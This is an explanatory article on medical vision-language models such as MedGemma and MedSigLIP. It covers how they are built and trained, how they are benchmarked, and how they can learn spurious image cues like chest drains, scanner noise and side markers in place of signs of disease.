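# Medical vision-language models and their robustness to spurious image features

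## What is a medical vision-language model, and what is a spurious image feature?

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is a computer model that processes medical images and text together. The image may be a chest X-ray, a slice of a CT or MRI scan, a photograph of skin or a microscope image of tissue. The text may be a question, a patient's history or a radiologist's report. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (Kalpélbé, Adaambiik and Peng, 2025) surveys the uses developers intend for these models, including suggesting a diagnosis, drafting a report, answering questions about an image and finding similar cases.

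A spurious image feature, or spurious cue, is a feature that is correlated with a diagnosis in the data but is not a sign of the disease. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on X-rays. Collapsed lungs and tubes therefore appear together in hospital archives, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It will then do well on patients who have already been treated but badly on undiagnosed patients, who are the ones it could help.

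### One X-ray, three tasks

Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which introduced a family of openly released medical models, includes an X-ray of this sort. Google prompted MedGemma to describe the findings briefly, as an expert radiologist would. Its output described a large left pneumothorax with a chest tube in place and a possible nodule in the right upper lobe. The radiologist had recorded a moderately large left hydropneumothorax (air together with some fluid) and several nodules in the right lung, probably metastases. The model got the main finding right but missed the fluid and most of the nodules. This is a single example chosen by Google, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy. It also doesn't show whether the air or the tube led the model to output "pneumothorax".

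Developers use these models for three main tasks. In classification, the model picks a label from a fixed list, such as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". In visual question answering, it answers a question in ordinary language, such as which lung has collapsed, by giving a short answer or choosing among options. In report generation, it drafts a radiologist's report, usually with a findings section that describes the observations and an impression section that summarizes them. When Google trained MedGemma further on hospital reports, it gave the model both the X-ray and the report's "indication", the line that states the reason for the examination.

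The tasks overlap. Google's team also trained MedGemma to classify pneumothorax by turning the label into a multiple-choice question. But what counts as a mistake depends on the task. "Chest tube in place" is a correct observation that belongs in a report, but the tube should not determine the answer when a model classifies whether a pneumothorax is present.

### Contrastive and generative models

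A contrastive VLM has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train both networks on batches of matched images and texts until the vector of an X-ray lies close to that of its own report and far from those of the other reports in the batch (Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal, 2026, *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*). CLIP is the general-purpose model that made this method popular, and MedCLIP, CheXzero and Google's MedSigLIP are medical versions.

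Such a model can classify a disease without labelled examples of it, which researchers call zero-shot classification. To test MedSigLIP this way, Google wrote one or more short texts for each possible answer, averaged their vectors, and measured the cosine similarity between each average and the image's vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) A formula called softmax then turns the similarities into scores that add up to 1. These scores are the output, and the model writes no text. For example, if an X-ray has a similarity of 0.30 with the text for pneumothorax and 0.24 with the text for its absence, plain softmax gives scores of 0.515 and 0.485.

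A generative VLM writes an answer by passing the image's features through a connecting layer into a language model, which treats them as part of the prompt. MedGemma, LLaVA-Med and MAIRA-2 work this way. Generative and contrastive models can share parts. For example, MedGemma's image encoder, the network that turns pixels into vectors, comes from the contrastive model MedSigLIP, so a cue that is prominent in the encoder's vectors is available to both models. Contrastive models' scores are easier to study because researchers can rank them across thousands of patients. A generative model's answer also depends on the prompt's wording and on what the language model learned from text alone.

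### Cues in the data, shortcuts in the model

A shortcut is a learned rule that uses a spurious cue in place of the signs of disease. A spurious cue in the training data does not always produce a shortcut, because a model trained on X-rays with many visible drains may still ignore them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut in the data from the decision rule a network learns. They define shortcuts as rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. In their example, a network recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow stands on a beach. A test set drawn from the same photographs would not expose the shortcut, because the cows there also stand on grass.

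Whether a cue is spurious depends on the question put to the model. For a patient picked at random from a ward, a chest drain is evidence of pneumothorax. But whoever inserted the drain already had a reason to, so the software adds little by confirming it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *MedQA-MM* about medical exam questions with images, where a chest drain may be the finding being tested, an arrow may define the task, and age or sex may be clinically necessary. They judge each question separately and do not ban whole classes of cue. That seems right, though it makes automatic screening harder.

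### Five kinds of cue

Acquisition traces are patterns that the scanner, its settings, the hospital's processing or the file format leave in the pixels. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 patient, device and protocol features in breast MRI and found that the two dominant spurious signals were the scanner's magnetic field strength, which affects the whole image, and the image's orientation. Some traces are too faint to see. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) added noise to chest X-rays at a level they had confirmed by eye was imperceptible, and image classifiers still learned to rely on it.

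Burned-in text is writing that forms part of the picture. X-rays commonly carry an "R" or "L" to show the side of the body, and some carry a word such as "PORTABLE", which means staff wheeled the machine to the bedside, often because the patient was too ill to move. Metal markers can carry the same kinds of information. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, for example by a metal token on the scan. It could then make reasonable predictions from how common pneumonia was at each hospital, while having learned little about pneumonia itself.

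Treatment devices include the chest drain, and also implants, shunts, surgical coils and dressings. Each can give away the disease or an earlier operation.

Medical images can contain information about patient attributes such as age, sex and race, even though these are not objects in the picture. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) cites studies in which models learned race or gender from chest X-rays. This is a problem when a disease is more common in one group than in another, because group membership then predicts the label. Juodelyte and colleagues add that an attribute is often a proxy for something physical, as ethnicity may be for skin colour in close-up photographs of skin.

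Some spurious features are marks that doctors and technicians leave on an image or on the patient, such as arrows, measuring calipers and ink. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of pen marks beside skin lesions. In mammography, staff stick small markers on the skin. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) reports circular markers in 4,905 of 22,012 hand-labelled images (22%). The researchers had sought out extra images with artefacts for that set, so the share in ordinary mammograms may well be lower.

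A real image can contain more than one of these kinds of feature. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) compared two makes of scanner in a Spanish collection and noticed that the images from one make also had an "R" in the corner. A model that told the makes apart might have used the noise or the letter. Other researchers group these features differently. Juodelyte and colleagues, for instance, class devices and image tags as "external" confounders, and noise and equipment differences as "imaging" confounders.

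### Neighbouring problems

A spurious cue adds misleading information to an image, whereas many artefacts remove information. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a review of software that repairs such damage, found 12 types of artefact in 18 studies. Metal streaks in CT scans were the most studied, and the others included motion blur, missing sections and jewellery. A model can miss a tumour behind a metal streak without having learned a bad rule, because the streak hides the evidence. Some objects both hide information and mislead. For example, a pacemaker covers part of the lung and also suggests heart disease.

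Spurious cues arise from routine care, whereas adversarial images are made deliberately to cause a model to err. *CoRPA* (2025), for example, describes a way to generate adversarial chest X-rays. Researchers also insert drains, letters or noise into images, but they do this to test whether the model's answer changes.

A model's text prior is the answer it would give without the image, based only on its training and the wording of the prompt. Across 13 configurations of open models, Wang and colleagues measured 62.63% accuracy on medical image questions with the full input and 53.96% with the image removed. A wrong answer may therefore come from the question's wording rather than from a misleading feature in the image.

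### Pixels and file headers

Hospitals usually store scans as DICOM files, which hold the image and a header with details such as the scanner's maker, the view and the date. Most medical VLMs never receive the header. For example, the image encoder described in Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) accepts only two-dimensional colour images with 256 intensity levels per channel, resized to 896 by 896 pixels. Someone can still type the scanner's name into the prompt, just as Google included the reason for the examination in its prompts for CT scans. Otherwise, the model's only information about the scanner comes from traces left in the pixels.

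Deleting header fields therefore does not hide an image's source, because the noise texture and any burned-in letters remain. Converting a DICOM file to JPG does not reliably remove them either, and the compression may leave its own trace.

### AUROC and calibration

Most studies of shortcuts report AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Suppose three patients with pneumothorax get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without it get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, the diseased patient has the higher score in eight (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy is less useful when a disease is rare. In the PadChest images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 0.4% showed a pneumothorax, so a program that always answered "no"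 would be right 99.6% of the time.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving all six scores changes the probabilities but leaves it at 0.89. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the disease is present. If a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them should have the disease; if only 50 do, the model is overconfident. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of MedCLIP's image encoder and reached an AUROC of 0.839 for pneumothorax and 0.905 for an enlarged heart, but the probabilities were overconfident in both cases. They also describe earlier work in which zero-shot MedCLIP gave probabilities clustered around 0.5 while its AUROC stayed in the usual range. This can happen because scores as close as 0.515 and 0.485 can still rank patients correctly.

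Neither AUROC nor calibration reveals a shortcut by itself. Suppose a test set contains ten patients with pneumothorax, eight of whom have a drain, and ten patients with neither. A program that detects only drains gives the eight a score of 1 and everyone else 0. It ranks the patient with pneumothorax higher in 80 of the 100 possible pairs and ties the other 20. Since a tie counts half, its AUROC is 0.90. If it gave a score of 0.17 instead of 0, its calibration would be close to perfect too, because two of the twelve patients without a drain have a pneumothorax. Yet on those twelve patients alone, its AUROC is 0.5. The program would score lower on real data, where many patients without a pneumothorax also have drains. But the share of drains in this example is plausible. In the NIH-CXR14 test images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 1,692 of the 2,665 with a pneumothorax show a drain.

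### Four collections of chest X-rays

Most of the experiments use the same few public collections. MIMIC-CXR, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, holds 377,110 images and 227,835 reports, according to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024). CheXpert has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, according to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). NIH-CXR14, also known as ChestX-ray14, comes from the US National Institutes of Health and contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. PadChest covers the years 2009 to 2017 at a hospital in Alicante, Spain. *PadChest* (2019), which introduced the collection, reports 168,861 images that 18 radiologists interpreted.

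For most of these images, software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports. The program in *CheXpert* (2019) searches the impression section for phrases that name a finding, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per finding. "No evidence of pneumothorax" would count as negative, while "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" counts as uncertain. A mention that fits none of the program's patterns counts as positive. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes labels that this program and a similar one, NegBio, extracted from the impression section, or from the findings section when a report had no impression. PadChest's makers also labelled part of their collection automatically, from Spanish reports.

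The method is cheap but makes errors. *CoRPA* reports frequent false positives where the software misread context or negation. Radiologists who worked on *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for judging reports, found that "unmentioned" overlapped heavily with "negative", and that cautious colleagues chose "uncertain" even when a finding was likely. Such errors may be correlated with spurious cues. Under CheXpert's default rule, a sentence like "chest tube in place for pneumothorax" could produce a positive label even after the lung has re-expanded, and the image would then show the tube but no pneumothorax.

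The collections used to train a model also affect how to interpret its test results. MedGemma's developers trained it on MIMIC-CXR and kept CheXpert and NIH-CXR14 out of its development, while MedCLIP's training data included both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Testing on CheXpert therefore measures how well MedGemma performs on a collection it wasn't trained on, but doesn't measure this for MedCLIP.

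## How is a model such as MedGemma built?

Google built the two main parts of MedGemma, an image encoder and a language model, by training general-purpose models further on medical data. The encoder began as SigLIP, a contrastive VLM for everyday images, and the language model as Gemma 3. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists three variants from 2025. A model for images and text with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a text-only model with 27 billion came out in May, and a 27-billion-parameter version that also takes images followed in July. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature Medicine*, describes this first generation.

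### From pixels to words

Software pads Google's example X-ray, which shows a collapsed left lung and a chest tube, then resizes it to 896 by 896 pixels and rescales the pixel values to between −1 and 1. Hospital X-rays often measure 2,000 pixels or more on each side, so resizing discards some fine detail before the model processes the image.

The encoder has about 400 million parameters. It divides the image into small patches, computes a vector for each and mixes information between them. The result is 256 vectors per image, according to Google. These vectors are called tokens, as are the word fragments a language model processes. If the tokens divided the image evenly, each would represent a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A chest tube would cross many squares, while a side marker might fit into one or two. But because the encoder mixes information between patches, a token can also carry information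 about distant parts of the image.

A connecting layer converts the image tokens into vectors of the size Gemma 3 uses for words. The language model processes these vectors together with the prompt and assigns a probability to each of the 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary. At a "temperature" of 0, the setting Google used for its medical tests, the software picks the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

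MedGemma wrote "pneumothorax" before "chest tube" in its output for this X-ray, so it can't have derived the diagnosis from an earlier mention of the tube. But the model had access to all 256 image tokens, including those that cover the tube, before it generated the first word. The word order therefore doesn't show which part of the image influenced the diagnosis.

### The sigmoid loss

SigLIP takes its name from its loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Xiaohua Zhai and colleagues introduced it in 2023. A batch of n images and their n texts allows n² pairings, of which n are correct. The loss treats every pairing as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together:

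L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ · (t · (xᵢ·yⱼ) + b) )

Here xᵢ is the vector of image i and yⱼ is the vector of text j. Both have length 1, so their dot product xᵢ·yⱼ is the cosine similarity. The label zᵢⱼ is +1 if text j belongs to image i and −1 if it doesn't. During training, the model learns the scale t, which stretches the similarities, and the bias b, which shifts them. The sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. The two sums run over all images and all texts, and log is the natural logarithm.

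Suppose that a batch contains one X-ray with a pneumothorax and one normal X-ray, each with its report, and that t is 10 and b is −5. The similarities below are invented.

| Image | Report | Similarity | z | t × similarity + b | Probability given to the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | 0.9 | +1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Pneumothorax | Normal | 0.3 | −1 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
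| Normal | Pneumothorax | 0.2 | −1 | −3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Normal | Normal | 0.8 | +1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The four losses add up to about 0.24, and dividing by n = 2 gives L = 0.12. If the normal X-ray had a similarity of 0.7 with the pneumothorax report, the probability given to the right answer (that they don't belong together) would fall to 0.119. The loss for that pairing would rise to 2.13, and L would be 1.16. Training would then move the vectors for that X-ray and report apart.

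CLIP's older loss uses softmax to score each image's own text relative to the other texts in the batch. The sigmoid version scores each image-text pair separately. Both losses count another patient's report as a mismatch, which is a drawback in medicine because two healthy patients may have nearly identical reports. Both also depend only on whether an image and text belong together, so a model can lower them by using any visible feature, including a chest tube, that helps to match the two.

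### Four stages of training

In the first stage, Google trained SigLIP's encoder further on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. About 32.6 million of these were histopathology patches, small squares cut from microscope images of tissue. The other 635,000 included 231,483 chest X-rays, 199,258 photographs of the retina, 59,979 CT slices and 51,049 skin images. Google gave the medical data a weight of only 2% in the training mixture and used SigLIP's original training data for the rest, so that the encoder would keep its general abilities.

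The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the encoder learned from X-rays. If Google drew the medical pairs in proportion to their number, only about one training example in 7,000 was a chest X-ray from MIMIC-CXR. MIMIC-CXR was also the only dedicated chest X-ray collection used to train version 1, and all of its images come from one Boston hospital. The encoder can't use a feature shared by all these images to tell the hospital's patients apart, but a feature that varies among them, such as the mark of a portable machine, could help it match an image to its report.

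The choice of CT and MRI slices may matter too. Google selected each added slice because a radiologist's report mentioned it in connection with an abnormal finding. These slices may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as their position in the body.

Google released the tuned encoder separately as MedSigLIP, together with a text encoder. It has the same weights as the encoder in MedGemma but takes images of 448 by 448 pixels. In a zero-shot test on 518 CheXpert images, MedSigLIP reached an average AUROC of 0.844 over 13 findings, compared with 0.824 for CXR Foundation, an earlier Google model that takes images of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. Its AUROC was 0.862 for pneumothorax and 0.852 for "support devices", which covers tubes, lines and pacemakers. Detecting a device is useful when a report should mention it, but the later stages of training can also use this information.

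The second stage adapted the language model to the new encoder. Google continued training Gemma 3 on its original mixture of text and images, with medical image-text pairs weighted at 10%, which amounted to about five passes over the medical data. Google computed the image tokens in advance to save memory, which is possible only if the encoder stays fixed. The language model learned to predict each text's next token from the image and the preceding text. If reports for patients with visible tubes often mention "pneumothorax", the model can learn to associate the two at this stage, even if the encoder represents the lung accurately.

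Google chose among the saved versions of the model by comparing their validation scores on chest X-ray reports and on questions about radiology, skin and eye images. If the validation data contain the same spurious cues as the training data, this method can't filter out versions that rely on them.

The third stage, distillation, used only text. A larger "teacher" model answered medical exam questions, and MedGemma learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave 70% to one answer and 20% to another, MedGemma learned both probabilities, not just the top answer. Google sampled 256 of the teacher's possible next tokens at each position because the full vocabulary would be too large. The questions included 182,806 from Indian medical entrance exams and about 200,000 that the teacher generated from five examples at a time. This stage can strengthen the text prior because it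 teaches which diagnoses go with which descriptions without images.

In the fourth stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer, a scoring rule assigns it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Google used reinforcement learning for all the post-training on images because it found that the model generalised better than after supervised training on fixed answers. But a reward based only on the right answer is the same whether the model relied on the edge of the collapsed lung or on the tube next to it. To prevent the model from relying on the tube, the reward would also have to depend on the evidence behind the answer.

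The last two stages changed the model's style as well as its knowledge. Google released a "pre-trained" version of the 4-billion-parameter model from before these stages and an "instruction-tuned" version from after them. RadGraph F1 measures how closely the findings in a generated report, and the relations between them, match those in the radiologist's report. On MIMIC-CXR reports, the pre-trained version scores 29.5 and the instruction-tuned version 21.9. Google attributes the gap to differences in reporting style, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has missed disease.

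Google also had a chest radiologist compare the pre-trained model's reports with the originals for 306 cases. The radiologist judged that 81% of the generated reports would lead to the same clinical decision as the original or a better one. This comparison is more informative than word matching, but it relied on a single reader, who knew which reports came from the model.

### Turning a CT scan into a colour picture

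A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units. Air is about −1,000, water is 0 and dense bone can exceed 1,000. The encoder accepts only 256 levels per colour channel, so fitting the whole range into one channel would erase small differences between soft tissues. Screens have a similar limit, so radiologists choose a "window", a range of values that they stretch from black to white.

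MedGemma uses three windows at once, one per colour channel. In MedGemma 1.5, the red channel covers −1,024 to 1,024 and shows everything from lung to bone, the green channel covers −135 to 215 and shows soft tissue, and the blue channel covers 0 to 80 and shows the brain and fresh bleeding. Version 1 used the same green and blue windows, but its red window ran from −1,225 to 1,025.

For example, fresh blood might measure 60 units and the brain tissue beside it 37. If software spreads each window evenly over levels 0 to 255, the blood gets (135, 142, 191) in red, green and blue, and the brain tissue gets (132, 125, 118). The two differ by 3 levels in red but by 73 in blue.

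MRI values have no fixed physical scale, so Google rescales each volume using its own minimum and maximum and copies the result into all three channels. One very bright spot, perhaps from metal, could darken everything else in the volume. Neither method is designed to remove acquisition traces. The training data for version 1.5 include several reconstructions of the same CT scan, made with different "kernels" (settings that make an image sharper or smoother). That could teach the model to ignore the kernel if the kernel isn't correlated with the diagnosis across patients.

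### What changed in MedGemma 1.5

*Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced in January 2026 an updated 4-billion-parameter model that handles whole CT scans, MRI scans and microscope slides, as well as pairs of X-rays taken at different times. It has the same architecture as version 1. Google froze the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and trained only the language model further. The encoder therefore still represents any cue that it represented in version 1 and still misses any sign of disease that it missed then. The further training could change only how the language model uses the encoder's vectors.

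The new training data are more varied. Google added 605,732 chest X-rays from a hospital system in India, so MedGemma's chest X-rays no longer all come from Boston. It also added 282,963 CT studies and 167,674 MRI studies from a network of US outpatient centres.

The encoder works on two-dimensional images, so the software feeds it a scan slice by slice. A query can contain up to 85 slices of 256 tokens each, or 21,760 tokens. Google chose this limit to keep the total, including the reason for the examination and the report, below 32,000 tokens during training. If a scan has more slices, the software picks 85 evenly spaced ones. From 340 slices it would keep about one in four, and a very small lesion could lie entirely in the slices it skipped.

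For a microscope slide, the software cuts the tissue into squares of 896 by 896 pixels at one of three magnifications. It keeps at most 126 squares (32,256 tokens), choosing them at random if there are more. The model may therefore have to describe a tumour from a sample that contains little of it. The name of the specimen in the prompt (such as "colon biopsy") could then have more influence on the answer.

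### Gains, losses and unseen test sets

The table gives Google's results for the two 4-billion-parameter models and for Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, its much larger general-purpose models. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. All scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Test | Measure | MedGemma 1 | MedGemma 1.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
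|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 5 findings | F1 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| NIH-CXR14, 3 findings | F1 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, labels checked by radiologists | F1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 85.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR, original labels | F1 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 37.8 | 39.4 |
| Retinal photographs (EyePACS) | Accuracy | 64.9 | 76.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Locating anatomy on X-rays | Overlap of boxes | 3.1 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
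| Change between two X-rays | Accuracy | 61.1 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 62.9 |
| CT scans, Google's own set | Accuracy | 58.2 | 61.1 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| MRI scans, Google's own set | Accuracy | 51.3 | 64.7 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| CT scans, CT-RATE | F1 | 23.5 | 26.9 | 8.5 | not tested |
| Radiology questions (SLAKE) | Word overlap | 72.3 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 62.8 |
| Radiology questions (VQA-RAD) | Word overlap | 49.9 | 48.1 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
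| Medical exam, text only (MedQA) | Accuracy | 64.4 | 69.1 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

Version 1.5 improved most on tasks for which version 1 had little or no training, such as locating anatomy. It barely changed on single chest X-rays and got slightly worse on NIH-CXR14. Its largest loss was 12.5 points, on SLAKE. Google points out that SLAKE and VQA-RAD are scored by word overlap with answers that aren't standardised. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to version 1's good results on them. Google also rewrote its prompts for version 1.5 and reports that such changes sometimes had a significant effect, so the comparison reflects the prompts as well as the models. Accuracy also fell from 39.1% to 33.8% on MMLU Pro, a broad non-medical test of general knowledge.

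The CT and MRI scores are less impressive than they look. Google balanced its own test sets equally between yes and no answers, so guessing would score 50%. MedGemma 1.5 scored 61.1% on CT, 11 points above guessing, while version 1 was close to guessing on MRI. The prompts also contained the patient's history, which may favour one answer before the model processes any slice. Google's figures for the MRI gain also differ slightly, with 11 points in the report's summary, 13.4 in its table and 14 in Golden and Mahvar.

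The two MIMIC-CXR rows show how much scores depend on the labels. For the first, Google used labels that radiologists had checked and left out uncertain or unmentioned findings. For the second, it used the original labels and counted such findings as absent. The test cases also differ, but the same model's score drops from 89.5 to 41.5, which is larger than any difference between models in either row.

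Few of these tests use data from sources that MedGemma never trained on. For version 1, Google marked the X-ray collections CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, and MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions, as unseen at every stage of development. Of these three, the version 1.5 report marks only MedXpertQA as unseen, but its list of added training data includes neither X-ray collection. Among the new imaging tests, Google marks only CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, as unseen. The others use separate patients or images from sources that also supplied training data, so a cue specific to one source could help the model in both training and testing.

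MedGemma's lead over Gemini is clearest on sources MedGemma trained on, such as the MRI and retinal images. On the two unseen X-ray collections, Gemini 3 Pro is ahead by 3 points on one and behind by 1.5 on the other. CT-RATE is an exception, with an F1 of 26.9 for MedGemma 1.5 and 8.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. But 26.9 is low, and a model that can interpret the scans could still score as low as Gemini if it answered "no" to nearly everything. Google also tuned the prompts by hand for MedGemma, which may have put Gemini at a disadvantage.

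Google tested version 1 on pneumothorax alone, using another set of unseen images from a public competition. The model had an accuracy of 85.9% and an F1 of 59.7. After further training on the competition's images, these rose to 87.8% and 71.5. Accuracy rose much less than F1 because most of the images show no pneumothorax.

Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* presents a second generation of two models based on Gemma 4, one with 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time, and a smaller one for phones and laptops. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) dates the release to 3 December 2026 and reports that the small model scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1%. The main additions are tools for searching patient records, calculating clinical scores and citing guidelines. The gains over Gemma 4 described in Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026) are in tests of such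 tool use. Google's announcement gives no imaging scores and doesn't describe the image encoder, so results for versions 1 and 1.5 may not carry over to MedGemma 2.

### Three other designs

MedCLIP, which Zifeng Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, addresses the problem of healthy patients with identical reports. Software extracts findings from the texts and compares them with the labels of the images, and the overlap determines how similar the image and text vectors should be. If an image has the labels "pneumothorax" and "support devices" and a sentence mentions only pneumothorax, the target similarity is 1/√2, or 0.71. Any normal X-ray can then match any normal report. Because MedCLIP doesn't need matched pairs, developers can use images that have labels but no reports, such as those in CheXpert. The method also carries over errors in the labels, and an image with a drain becomes a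 partial match for any sentence about a device.

LLaVA-Med (2023), from Microsoft, has a particularly simple connector. A general CLIP encoder produces the image vectors, and a single matrix multiplication converts each one into the form the language model uses for words. The developers first trained only this matrix, on 600,000 figures and captions from medical papers. They then trained the matrix and the language model on 60,000 conversations about images, which GPT-4 had written from the captions and related text without access to the images. Some answers may therefore contain details that are not visible in the image, which could teach the model to rely on its text prior. Figures in papers also often carry arrows and letters that point to the finding.

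Microsoft's MAIRA-2 (2024) writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports and can draw boxes around what it describes. Its encoder was trained on X-rays without any text, using DINOv2, a method that trains the network to produce similar vectors for different crops of one image and to fill in hidden patches. Such an encoder can learn details that radiologists don't write down, which could include subtle disease but also scanner noise and corner markers. A trained adapter connects the frozen encoder to a language model, which also receives the reason for the examination and, where available, a side view and the previous image and report. The previous report is valuable to a radiologist, but the model could copy findings from it.

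Google lists a RadGraph F1 of 34.6 for MAIRA-2 and 29.5 for MedGemma. The scores aren't directly comparable because MAIRA-2 writes only the findings, while MedGemma also had to write the impression.

### What medical training adds to an encoder

MedGemma does much better than the unmodified Gemma 3 on medical images. For the 4-billion-parameter models, Google reports that MedGemma has an F1 of 48.1 on CheXpert, against 32.6 for Gemma 3, and an accuracy of 64.9% on retinal photographs, against 14.4%. These gains are the combined effect of all four stages of training. The retinal questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. Gemma 3 scored below that, which suggests that part of MedGemma's gain came from learning how to use the answer scale.

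A fairer test of the encoder leaves out the language model. In *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, Takeda and Sakai (2026) used medical and general models to extract image vectors from eight datasets, then trained a linear classifier on each set of vectors, holding out 20% of the images for testing. The table compares the accuracy of two medical models with that of the general models they come from.

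| Images | SigLIP | MedSigLIP | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, tumours | 95% | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 | 90% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 95% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Breast ultrasound, tumours | 78% | 82% | 78% | 82% |
| Breast tissue, tumours | 85% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Cervical cells | 59% | 64% | 56% | 54% |
| Retina, diabetic eye disease | 53% | 66% | 57% | 57% |
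| Skin lesions | 76% | 77% | 74% | 73% |

MedSigLIP beats SigLIP on all eight datasets, by 4.4 points on average. The largest gain, 13 points, is on retinal images, which is plausible because it was trained on nearly 200,000 of them. The retinal dataset used for this comparison has only 1,200 images, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. LLaVA-Med beats LLaVA by only half a point on average, possibly because its original training recipe left the image encoder frozen.

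Takeda and Sakai conclude that medical training brings no clear advantage and that a stronger text encoder matters more. They base this partly on LLM2CLIP, a general model that uses a large language model to encode text and that matched or beat several medical models. But LLM2CLIP is no more accurate than MedSigLIP on any of the eight datasets. They also class MedSigLIP as a model that uses a large language model to encode text, although Google derived it from SigLIP, which has the same basic design and scored lower throughout. Their results support the narrower conclusion that medical training helps when it changes the encoder and the data are good.

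Data quality seems to matter. On images of cervical cells, LLaVA-Med and two other models trained on figures from medical papers scored between 54% and 58%, no better than the versions of general CLIP, which scored 57% to 58%. Takeda and Sakai attribute this to the charts and diagrams in such collections. An encoder can also do well without learning from text. UNI, which was trained on a large collection of tissue images without captions, reached 91% on breast tissue, compared with 87% for MedSigLIP.

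These scores don't show which features the classifiers used. A linear classifier can use anything in the vectors that predicts the label, so some of MedSigLIP's advantage could come from representing spurious cues, as well as signs of disease, more clearly.

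## Why do medical image models learn cues that are not signs of disease?

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data. The model can do this by using signs of disease, but also by using any other visible feature that correlates with the disease. For example, if patients imaged on one scanner have the disease more often than those imaged on another, the model can reduce its errors by recognising the scanner.

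### Two scanners

Suppose a hospital collects 10,000 chest X-rays. Scanner A stands on the wards and scanner B in an outpatient clinic.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A (wards) | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Scanner B (clinic) | 240 | 7,760 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Both | 840 | 9,160 | 10,000 | 8.4% |

A model that detects only the scanner could output "diseased" for scanner A and "healthy" for scanner B. It would correctly label 600 of the 840 diseased patients, a true-positive rate of 0.714, and wrongly label 1,400 of the 9,160 healthy patients as diseased, a false-positive rate of 0.153. The AUROC of a model with only two possible outputs is (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate)/2, so this model's AUROC would be 0.78. It would be about the same on a test set drawn at random from the same 10,000 images.

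Among patients imaged on the same scanner, whether A or B, everyone gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. It also falls to 0.5 in any hospital where the disease is equally common among the two scanners' patients, because the model then flags the same share of diseased and healthy people.

Classifiers usually minimise the log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Without any information about the image, a model does best by giving every patient an 8.4% probability of disease, for a loss of 0.288. Giving 30% to scanner A's patients and 3% to scanner B's lowers the loss by a fifth, to 0.230, without using any information from the lungs.

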